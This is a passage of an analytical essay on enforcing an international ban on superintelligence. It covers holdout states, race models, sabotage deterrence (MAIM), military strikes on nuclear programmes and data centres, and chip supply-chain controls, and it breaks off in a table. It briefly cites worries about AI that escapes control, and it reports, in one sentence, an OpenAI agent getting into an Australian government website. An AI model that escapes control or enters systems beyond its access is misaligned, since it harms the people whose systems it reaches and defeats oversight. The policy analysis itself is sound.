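The 20 countries have roughly 15% of world output and 6% of world population. If every EU state joined, the group would pass the output threshold in Amadori and colleagues' plan but still have less than a tenth of the world's people. The Netherlands and Germany were among the first signatories, while Japan and South Korea were not. The UAE also signed, so a state can apparently support international controls while tying its AI industry to America's. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the statement as "just a call to action" but says it may be a sign that middle powers are learning to coordinate.

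Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI the day after its release, as Aguirre (2026) notes in *Statement*. That week's appeals did not change his position, and the signatories had set no penalty for refusing.

Some British and Canadian legislators want their governments to go further. The British MPs and peers who backed Sobel's bill also asked the government to build "a coalition of the willing" and use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a treaty, Stan reports. More than 30 Canadian MPs and senators support ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which urges Canada to negotiate a prohibition with verification, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. Neither government has adopted these proposals.

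Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, is instead working through the G20. He wants its members to sign a "Manchester compact" on human control of AI in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, so this plan needs their cooperation from the start.

### Landmines and nuclear weapons

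Smaller states have more than once banned a weapon over the objections of countries with large stocks of it. Canada launched the negotiations that produced the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which outlaws antipersonnel landmines. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined.

Even so, many countries outside the treaty moved toward its terms. More than 50 countries once made these mines, and only about a dozen still do or keep the option open. The legal trade has almost disappeared. The United States stopped exporting mines before the treaty existed, so the treaty does not explain that decision. But in 2014 President Obama gave up their use everywhere except the Korean peninsula. President Trump reversed that policy in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022 but agreed to send mines to Ukraine in 2024.

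The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has changed much less. States adopted it in 2017 by 122 votes to one, and more than 70 have since become parties. The Netherlands, the only NATO member at the talks, cast the vote against. Some investors have dropped companies that make nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and none has given up a warhead because of the treaty. In 2020 the United States urged countries that had ratified it to withdraw.

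Neither treaty punishes outsiders with trade restrictions, so neither tests the most important part of Amadori and colleagues' plan. They do suggest how far disapproval alone can go. It worked fairly well against landmines, which most armies could do without, and hardly at all against weapons that governments consider essential to their survival. If American and Chinese leaders come to see superintelligence as decisive, they will treat it more like nuclear weapons than landmines. Partial success against landmines still saves many lives, but it would be worth much less against superintelligence.

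The landmine treaty has also lost members because of a state that stayed outside. After Russia invaded Ukraine and laid mines there on a vast scale, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided they could no longer do without mines, and by early 2026 all five had left. Finland, Estonia and Latvia were among the countries that called for control of AI that September.

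## The case that holdouts would defeat a ban

Five of Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty because Russia, which never joined it, had become too dangerous. Sceptics expect a superintelligence ban to fail in much the same way, but faster. Some of their arguments are about incentives and apply even if nearly every government wants a ban. Others come from governments that object to an international authority over AI, or to the two countries that would run it.

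### The careful stop and the careless continue

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wants a ban, warns that if only some states join, the most cautious developers will slow down while the reckless race ahead. Economists call this adverse selection. The governments that stay out would be those that worry least, so whoever built superintelligence would probably be careless. Kumar (2026), in the Indian newspaper column *Ahimsa against extinction*, doubts that either superpower will slow down first, because the other may surge ahead.

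Some states would stay out because of an honest mistake about the risk. Suppose twenty governments study the same evidence and reach different estimates of the risk, scattered around the true figure. Those that underestimate it most will stay out. The more governments that could build superintelligence, the further the lowest estimate is likely to fall below the true risk.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition leads developers to neglect safety. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the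 enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

President Trump talks as if the value of *e* were high. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can't be any more careful than that without inviting a challenge. Averaged over all possible leads, the probability of disaster is

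1 − μ / [e(n + 1)]

as long as μ is no larger than e. If both are 1, the probability is 83% with five teams and 67% with two. If the two teams also halve their enmity, it falls to 42%.

Fewer teams make the race safer, but the effect depends on which teams leave. The model spreads capabilities evenly, so the average gap between second and third place is the same as between first and second. If the strongest one or two of five teams stop, the new leader has no more room for caution than the old one had, and the risk stays at 83%. Armstrong and colleagues do not work through the case where the leaders stop, but it resembles a pause by the United States and China that the two countries fail to enforce abroad.

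Every team in the model is also equally willing to take risks, so the model leaves out adverse selection. If the holdouts were more reckless than the states that stopped, the risk would be higher than these figures.

The model assumes that some team always builds an AI, and a ban would try to make that assumption false. Only relative capability counts in the model, so five weak teams are as certain to produce an AI as five strong ones. In reality, a state without chips may never build one, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team relies on this when it calls development outside the agreement a "losing bet". A ban that left only one holdout would also remove competition, and in the model a team without a rival has no reason to skimp on safety.

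Enforcement could bring the pressure back, though, because a government that expects sabotage next year has a good reason to finish this year, even if nobody else is racing. Better intelligence could also increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If several states stayed out of the ban, a coalition that published what it knew about their progress might make them hurry.

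Advocates of a ban can fairly reply that the race already rewards carelessness without one. Even if pausing the leaders leaves the risk unchanged, it gains time, a benefit the model leaves out. That is a good reason to prefer a partial ban to none, provided the holdouts are not much more reckless than today's leaders. But if a reckless state is close to building superintelligence when that time runs out, the coalition will have few options other than force.

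### How a few refusals could spread

Suppose ten states have enough chips to pursue superintelligence. The most nervous will keep to the ban only if no state with that many chips is outside it. The next will tolerate one outsider, the next two, and so on. If all ten join and no other state has enough chips, the ban holds. If an eleventh state has enough chips and refuses to join, the most nervous member leaves. That makes two outsiders, which is too many for the next member, so it leaves too, and this continues until all ten have left.

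Suppose the second member could tolerate two outsiders instead of one. Then only one member would leave, and the ban would not collapse. A small difference in one state's tolerance can therefore determine whether a ban survives. Nobody knows which of the two cases the real world resembles, and governments may not know how many outsiders they would tolerate until someone leaves.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team gives reasons to think these limits could be low. Members have to watch every state outside the ban, so the work is greatest at the start, when few members share it. Lobbying by companies that fear unregulated foreign rivals could also spread reluctance from one country to the next.

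The MIRI team proposes having the United States and China bear most of the early burden and keeping chips away from outsiders, since members can tolerate many outsiders that have no chips. The landmine treaty offers some evidence that members will tolerate outsiders. Five states left, but about 160 stayed, mostly countries that do not fear a Russian invasion. But distance from a holdout would reassure members much less if the danger were superintelligence.

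A minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty binds nobody until certain states have joined, can deal with part of the problem. The 20% rule in the middle-power plan works this way, although it counts output and population and names no country. If a treaty's clause named the United States and China, neither would have to stop while the other continued. Naming them would also reassure a country like France that it was not giving up its own AI industry for nothing.

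But such a clause lets any state whose ratification is essential demand something in return. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only after ratification by countries responsible for at least 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

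Requiring ratification by a long list of named states is riskier still. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine had still not done so in 2025, including the United States, China and India. The treaty may have done some good anyway, since North Korea was the only country that openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025. A superintelligence ban would have to take effect sooner, because laboratories would keep working and companies would keep buying chips until it did.

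The clause also does nothing about a member that leaves later. Negotiators could add that everyone's duties lapse if a named state withdraws, but then a single withdrawal would automatically end the ban. Without that provision, the remaining members would still be bound while a powerful rival works toward superintelligence, and they may well decide to leave too. The clause doesn't help with a state that looked too weak to name at the start but has since become capable of building superintelligence, either.

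### Who may make the rules

On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). MeriTalk reported that Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the council that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control superintelligence. Like Trump, he was using "superintelligence" to mean advanced AI in general, so he was also rejecting schemes much milder than a ban.

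His main reason was that American representatives would make the rules for Americans, and other governments should do the same for their own people. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that he also saw no reason to pause development, because Washington had already acted to keep it safe. He listed work with AI companies on testing, clearinghouses to coordinate fixing security flaws, and guidance on how existing criminal law applies.

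Another of his reasons was that governments do not yet know enough. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted international bodies to help countries build their own expertise.

Kratsios had taken the same position in New Delhi in February. Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* quotes him as saying that AI cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control". He added that no country can be self-sufficient in AI, and that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology. He was speaking at a session on American AI exports, so the advice also suited American companies.

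Russia raised different objections that would be just as awkward for a ban. Its deputy UN ambassador, Alexander Repkin, told the same meeting that Western countries dominate the Security Council and might use it to impose a self-serving approach to AI. He said that each state decides for itself how humans should control AI, and that any international dialogue must proceed by consensus. A consensus rule would let one determined holdout block a ban before anyone had signed it. РАПСИ's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) reports that he also asked for fair access to the technology for every state, especially in the global South.

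Other governments at the meeting did not share this view. France called for an international framework, and Britain said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, but none of these governments proposed a ban.

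Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helps lead the UN's scientific panel on AI, gave the best answer to Kratsios. He described AI as a threat that no member of the Council "can contain alone". An example had emerged that day, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent built by OpenAI had got into an Australian government website in June. Australia's parliament can make laws for Australians, but it cannot control how an American company trains its models. If each country may regulate only at home, the countries that build the most dangerous systems decide how much risk everyone else takes.

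Treaties are also a normal use of sovereignty. The US Senate would have to approve this one by a two-thirds vote, and Congress could pass the Sanders–Casar bill without a treaty. Kratsios's democratic principle therefore allows a ban that Americans choose for themselves. It is much harder to reconcile with MIRI's draft, which would give Beijing a veto over decisions of the council that runs the agreement. Many American politicians who would accept a domestic ban might refuse to accept that veto. Majority voting would not satisfy them either, because other countries could then outvote the United States.

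These replies also assume that the danger is real. MeriTalk reports that in his speech the day before, Trump mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all". An administration that dismisses the danger has little reason to share control of a technology it believes it leads in. Advocates have to convince it that the risk is real or wait for the next administration.

### A ban run by two powers

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only as a country without them. After India carried out more tests in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, defended them in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. The title of his essay, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), became the best-known form of India's complaint. Singh called the non-proliferation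 regime discriminatory because it approved the weapons of the five permanent members of the Security Council while lecturing everyone else on disarmament.

Singh argued that India had long asked for either global disarmament or equal security for all. It had received neither, and it lay between nuclear-armed China and Pakistan. He asked why deterrence would work in the West but not in India.

George Perkovich, an American scholar of nuclear policy, thought it foolish to dismiss the moral part of this complaint as irrelevant to strategy. He wrote in 1998, in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Forum #20 — Think Again*, that Indian officials had been calling the regime a form of apartheid since the late 1960s. He thought people could recognise the charge's political power, particularly in former colonies, without agreeing with it. He expected no nuclear power, recognised or not, to give up its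 weapons without equity.

Similar complaints about AI are already common in India. Kumar is alarmed by superintelligence, but he also sees its concentration in two countries as a separate danger and wants India to have a say in decisions about it. *The true meaning of sovereign AI power*, in the Hindustan Times, warns that if the countries with the strongest models write the safety standards, others may have to follow them to get access. It adds that a seat in an international organisation is not the same as influence.

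Recent events have made this worry more reasonable. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block users outside the United States from its most capable models, and the company briefly suspended them for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 1 July. A *Best of Both Sides* column in The Indian Express concluded that access to frontier AI had become a privilege that Washington could revoke at will. Chinese officials have reportedly discussed limiting foreign access to some of China's best models, but had announced no decision when Hindustan Times reported this.

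Some countries are looking for ways to depend less on the United States and China. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) draws on the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates. She considers full independence unrealistic for most countries but does not think they must therefore rely on either power. India and France have proposed a partnership based on democratic values and open infrastructure, according to *Two sides to China's open AI proposal* in the Hindustan Times. A US–China council with the power to approve these countries' training runs would create the kind of dependence they are trying to avoid.

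China would also have to defend an arrangement that resembles what it now attacks. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that Fu Cong accused "certain major Powers" at the Security Council of seeking digital hegemony and said AI should not become a game for rich countries. If Beijing joined Washington in rationing the world's chips, the developing countries it has courted would surely remind it of Fu's remarks.

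Advocates of a ban have a strong reply. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so a ban would bind its founders from the first day, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons and denied them to the rest. The founders would also give up the most, since they are the closest to building superintelligence. A farmer in Kenya now bears the risk of a disaster caused by AI built in California or Hangzhou, and has no say in whether to take that risk. A ban would remove that injustice even if two powers enforced it.

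Unfairness doesn't usually keep states out of a treaty. Nearly every country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it treats nuclear and non-nuclear states differently. India refused, but it had a security reason as well as a grievance about unfairness. A superintelligence ban that stopped China's projects would weaken the security reason for staying out.

This does not answer the complaint about existing AI. Under MIRI's draft, companies could keep selling large models they had trained before the ban, but a company in Bangalore could not legally train one of the same size. An Indian government would see this as another cut-off date that favours those who developed the technology first.

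India would also find it hard to let a Chinese inspector approve its companies' training runs, because the two countries have a disputed border where their soldiers killed one another in 2020. This would be especially hard if India had no matching power over Chinese companies. India could object to such inspections even if it fully accepted the case against superintelligence.

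## Stopping a holdout by sabotage or military force

The threat of sabotage may deter a government from building superintelligence even if it rejects a ban. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, proposed this form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. The paper argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it produce an AI that could dominate others or escape control. The sabotage could range from covert interference with a training run to the destruction of data centres, and a government that expected it would have much less reason to start such a project.

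Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a standoff in which states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to attack a rival's project while it is still under way. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers leave each other alone because each could retaliate even after a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope it would hold back superintelligence for some years, until governments have better ways to check on one another. MAIM can start without a treaty, although they think the more stable versions would include inspections.

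The threat of sabotage or military force can stop a holdout only if someone notices its superintelligence project in time and is able to disable it. The holdout also has to believe the threat, and the attacker has to be able to withstand retaliation.

### Noticing a project in time

The paper's main red line, the activity that would trigger sabotage, is a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, by most projections, such a fleet would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to respond.

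MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this red line is dangerously late. If the process took only weeks, rivals might not identify it before it finished. It may also lack a clear beginning, because each new model can do a little more of the research than the last, and no single step seems to justify a war. Developers often fail to predict what their next model will do, and foreign spies would struggle even more. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it could not detect until the inspections had begun.

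Jason Ross Arnold lists further difficulties in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that cost far less to develop than its American rivals. The work is also spread across many laboratories, and spying to monitor them looks much like spying to steal their secrets. A government could miss a real project or attack a stockpile of chips that a rival had bought for an ordinary cloud service.

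False alarms would be common even with good intelligence, as long as banned projects are rare. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 suspicious data centres hide one. Analysts correctly identify 90% of these and wrongly accuse 5% of the innocent sites. They would then accuse 45 guilty sites and about 48 innocent ones, so an accusation would be wrong about half the time. (The figures are made up, and nobody knows the real ones.)

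Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair answer about deliberate provocation, but it helps less with a government that doesn't realise it is close to the line, or with a state deciding whether its evidence justifies an attack.

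### Doing enough damage

Frontier AI looks easy to sabotage at present. Hendrycks and Khoja point to its expensive hardware, fragile supply chains and poor security at most laboratories. The largest data centres are also hard to put underground because they produce so much heat.

MIRI doubts that this is enough. Engineers who notice interference with a training run can go back to the last good copy of the model, and an attack on hardware is unlikely to reach every site before the owners react. In tabletop exercises about an AI race, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other. The essay's author had not seen sabotage stop either side's progress, although he calls the sample limited. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that deterrence would slow AI development but not stop it permanently.

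Delay alone may not change a government's mind. In the first section's example, a project with a one-in-five chance of success was still worth pursuing, so a government that expected sabotage to stop its project four times out of five would go ahead, unless it also feared a further loss, such as the billions it had spent on the data centre. MIRI therefore expects threats against AI projects to grow into threats against other targets, and the risk of war to rise.

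Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage could still be useful against a government determined to continue. The government would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it kept hardening its sites despite warnings and offers to negotiate, it would also reveal its intentions to everyone else.

The value of a delay depends on how much research advances elsewhere in the meantime. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a project that lost all its chips and took two years to recover would need only a ninth as many to do the same work in the same time. Without limits on research, saboteurs could therefore have to target ever smaller projects.

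Most of these critics have the United States and China in mind. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But the imagined holdout with 20,000 chips might have them all in a few buildings, which would probably be harder to find than to damage.

### Being believed, and living with the response

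Fear of retaliation may deter a state from attacking a data centre. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the Trump administration said in 2018 that it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders might assume that China was bluffing.

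Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, and he admits that the steps are connected, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. The odds would surely be better if the United States and China were jointly threatening a small country.

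Mazarr, of the American research institute RAND, worries that if both sides did believe the threats, each would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, and a misreading could start a war. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify an attack. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and he wants to protect American data centres by hiding, dispersing and hardening them. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the American AI industry more resilient.

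This might well make a superpower race safer, but it would make a ban harder to enforce, because a holdout could buy the same protection if resilient data centres became normal. Hendrycks and his co-authors instead want data centres to stay vulnerable, and to be built far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to other forms of sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

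### What a ban would change

MIRI proposes to address the problem of late red lines by drawing them much earlier, around advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Its later draft agreement does this by limiting chip clusters and training runs. A holdout would know what those limits were even though it had not accepted them.

Members could also pool their intelligence. If the United States bombed a data centre on American evidence alone, other governments might suspect it of trying to cripple a competitor. They would find the case more convincing if Chinese analysts agreed and both countries had already stopped their own projects. Under MAIM without a ban, the attacker may still be trying to build superintelligence itself.

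The ban's greatest effect might be on what happens after an attack. The parties' promise not to treat a measured strike as aggression should keep the founders from coming into conflict with each other, and the holdout would probably have to retaliate without support from either superpower. The lack of superpower support would matter less if Russia were also outside the ban and chose to help the holdout.

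A holdout's work could stay hidden even under a ban, so a coalition that waited for proof of a forbidden training run might act too late. If the coalition acted as soon as it found unmonitored chips, it would have more time but would also attack more sites where no forbidden training was happening.

Yudkowsky and Soares think such enforcement already has a precedent. The website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. That strike and earlier attacks on nuclear programmes give some idea of how long force can delay a programme.

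### Osirak, Syria and Stuxnet

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up, to keep Iraq from making plutonium for bombs. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the raid had led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret weapons programme.

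She found that the raid had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, and the new programme was badly run. Even so, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted its work in 1991. The raid may have delayed an Iraqi bomb by years, but nobody can say how many, because it also gave Iraq a stronger reason to build one. Other governments underestimated how far the secret work had gone until inspectors uncovered it after the war.

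Israel's attack on a reactor in Syria in September 2007 is a better argument for force. Syria did not retaliate or rebuild, and civil war began there in 2011. Israel said nothing publicly about the attack for years, which probably made it easier for Syria's president not to respond. MIRI's draft requires attackers to make their actions public, which might make it harder for a holdout's leaders to back down quietly.

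Stuxnet was a computer worm, attributed by most experts to the United States and Israel, that was meant to slow Iran's uranium enrichment without a war. Around 2009 and 2010, it broke roughly 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, which MIRI puts at about 11% of those it could have affected. American officials later claimed a delay of 18 months to two years. Others doubted that, because Iran replaced the machines and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The worm also spread to computers in many other countries. Iran built up its own cyber forces, and Iranian hackers later attacked American banks.

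### The strikes on Iran

In June 2025, during a 12-day war, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites to destroy its ability to make material for a bomb. Early American estimates of how long the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to two years.

The physical damage was severe. *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme*, a survey by the European think tank ECFR, says the attacks probably destroyed many of the 18,000 centrifuges operating at Iran's two main enrichment sites. The attacks also destroyed Iran's only plant for turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges need. Israel killed an estimated 11 to 20 nuclear scientists. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* reports that Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said in October 2026 that his inspectors had seen no repair or reconstruction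 at the damaged sites since June 2025.

However, Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors after the war. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported in November 2025 that Iran had let them back into some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones, and that the IAEA had lost track of the nuclear material there. That material included about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA believes much of it is buried at Isfahan, but ECFR warns that Iran may have moved some of it before or during the bombing.

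In February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and attacks, according to JNS's *IAEA*. Late that month, the United States and Israel went to war against Iran again. President Trump said he had to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, although his intelligence director wrote in testimony that Iran had made no effort to restore its enrichment capability. The earlier strikes may have made a second war unnecessary, but with inspectors shut out, it was hard to be sure.

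The fighting left doubts about what remained of Iran's nuclear program. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported expert warnings that Iran might still hold the uranium. In November, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared in 2025 but never let the agency inspect. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) adds that the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

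Iran's experience supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that governments will use force to stop a technology they fear. The results are less encouraging. Sixteen months without visible rebuilding is an achievement, but the attackers fought a second war in that time and still couldn't account for the uranium.

A holdout's AI models would be hard to trace. A trained model is a file that fits on a few portable drives, so staff could carry away a copy before an attack. Bombing would work better before a dangerous model existed, but the attacker would then have the least evidence that the project was dangerous.

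### Attacks on data centres

Iran's retaliation in 2026 gave the first real evidence of what weapons do to large commercial data centres. On 1 March, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size. Iran said it chose the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the American military. Amazon declined to comment on the claim.

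The attack disrupted several major banks in the UAE, a payments company and a ride-hailing and delivery service. It had little effect outside the region, and Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere, according to Associated Press' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the data centres hit in the war were still offline in September.

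Hendrycks and Khoja seem to be right that data centers are easy to damage and slow to repair. A holdout with one large site could lose most of its computing power for months. It would recover much faster if it could rent capacity abroad, as Amazon's customers could. An attack might also cut off banks and hospitals that had nothing to do with superintelligence.

The same weakness would expose the coalition to retaliation. The facilities monitored under MIRI's draft would be convenient targets for an angry holdout. It might attack those in poorly defended member states that had played no part in the original attack, and these states might then regret joining.

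### Holdouts with nuclear weapons

If the United States and China led a ban, seven other nuclear-armed states could refuse to join: Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Under the middle-power plan, the most likely holdouts are the United States and China, so military force would be nearly useless.

Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes have nearly always hit countries that did not yet have a bomb, as when Israel attacked Iraq, Syria and Iran. One exception was in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles toward nuclear-armed Israel's Dimona reactor, but they missed, and the two countries were already exchanging threats in the middle of a war. A country that attacks a nuclear-armed state has to destroy every weapon or accept that a remaining one might reach one of its own cities.

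The United States and the Soviet Union both held back from attacking China's nuclear sites. The Kennedy administration considered an attack and sounded out Moscow about cooperating, but China tested its first bomb in 1964 without interference. In 1969, during fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react to a strike on the sites. China had a small arsenal by then, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

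Nuclear weapons may protect an AI project less than the record suggests. Once a country has the bomb, a strike can no longer prevent it from getting one, so an attacker has less to gain. A nuclear-armed holdout would not yet have superintelligence, so an attacker could still gain a great deal by stopping it. Nuclear weapons also don't deter every limited attack. Ukrainian drones destroyed several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

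That gives some support to the view that a coalition could sabotage one data centre without starting a nuclear war. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival and had little to lose by provoking Russia further. Coalition members would be at peace with the holdout until they attacked it, and they would be trying to take away something its leaders might consider essential to their country's future.

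In September 2026, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged the US government to consider strikes on Chinese data centres if China came close to building an AI that matched humans across a wide range of tasks. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called attacks based on what the centres might do in future "the height of recklessness".

None of the seven has more than a small share of the world's AI chips. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage other countries' projects, because it cannot compete in AI, so it could be more dangerous as an attacker than as a developer. Britain, France, India and Israel have better prospects of building advanced AI, but they also have long-standing ties with the United States, which could try persuasion before anyone threatened military force.

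A nuclear-armed ally can sometimes protect a country that has no nuclear weapons of its own. Russia says it has stationed nuclear weapons in Belarus, so an attack on a data centre there could bring the coalition into conflict with Russia. If only unprotected holdouts had to fear bombing, a government that wanted superintelligence would have a new reason to first get nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. North Korea has nuclear weapons and nobody has attacked its nuclear sites, while the United States and Israel have attacked Iran twice since 2025.

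## Denying chips and chipmaking equipment

By controlling the supply of chips, a coalition could hold back even a state whose nuclear weapons deter an attack on its data centres. North Korea has had nuclear weapons since 2006 and still has almost no AI computing capacity. How well chip controls work depends mostly on whether China is in the coalition and on how many chips a holdout already has.

### From design to server

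Nvidia designs most AI chips, and AMD, Google and other American companies design most of the rest. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, expects Chinese companies to ship about 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, around 13% of the world total. A good team can design a new chip in a few years, but buyers also want software that makes thousands of chips work together. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. It could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI, and went back to Nvidia.

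A factory prints the design onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer, using light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which a machine makes by firing lasers at tiny drops of tin tens of thousands of times a second. Most materials absorb this light, so the machine must steer it with extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses. ASML is the only company that makes these machines. It depends on two German firms, Zeiss for the mirrors and TRUMPF for the lasers, and has more than 800 suppliers in all. Developing the light source took ASML and its partners over 20 years, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. ASML sells only about 50 EUV machines a year, each roughly the size of a bus, so a coalition could keep track of every one.

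Other machines lay down thin films, etch them and check for flaws. Most come from three American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Japanese firms also supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals that coat the wafer.

TSMC uses this equipment to make almost all leading AI processors in only a couple of plants. Even TSMC, which announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, took more than four years to start producing chips there.

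Ordinary memory can't deliver data to the processor fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips right beside the processor. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC then does most of the packaging, which means mounting the processor and its memory on a base with thousands of tiny wires. Taiwanese and American firms assemble the packaged chips into servers.

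| Step | Main suppliers | Time for a newcomer to replace them | Governments that can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and other American firms, well over 80% | 3–5 years, longer for software | United States |
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | more than 10 years | Netherlands, Germany, United States |
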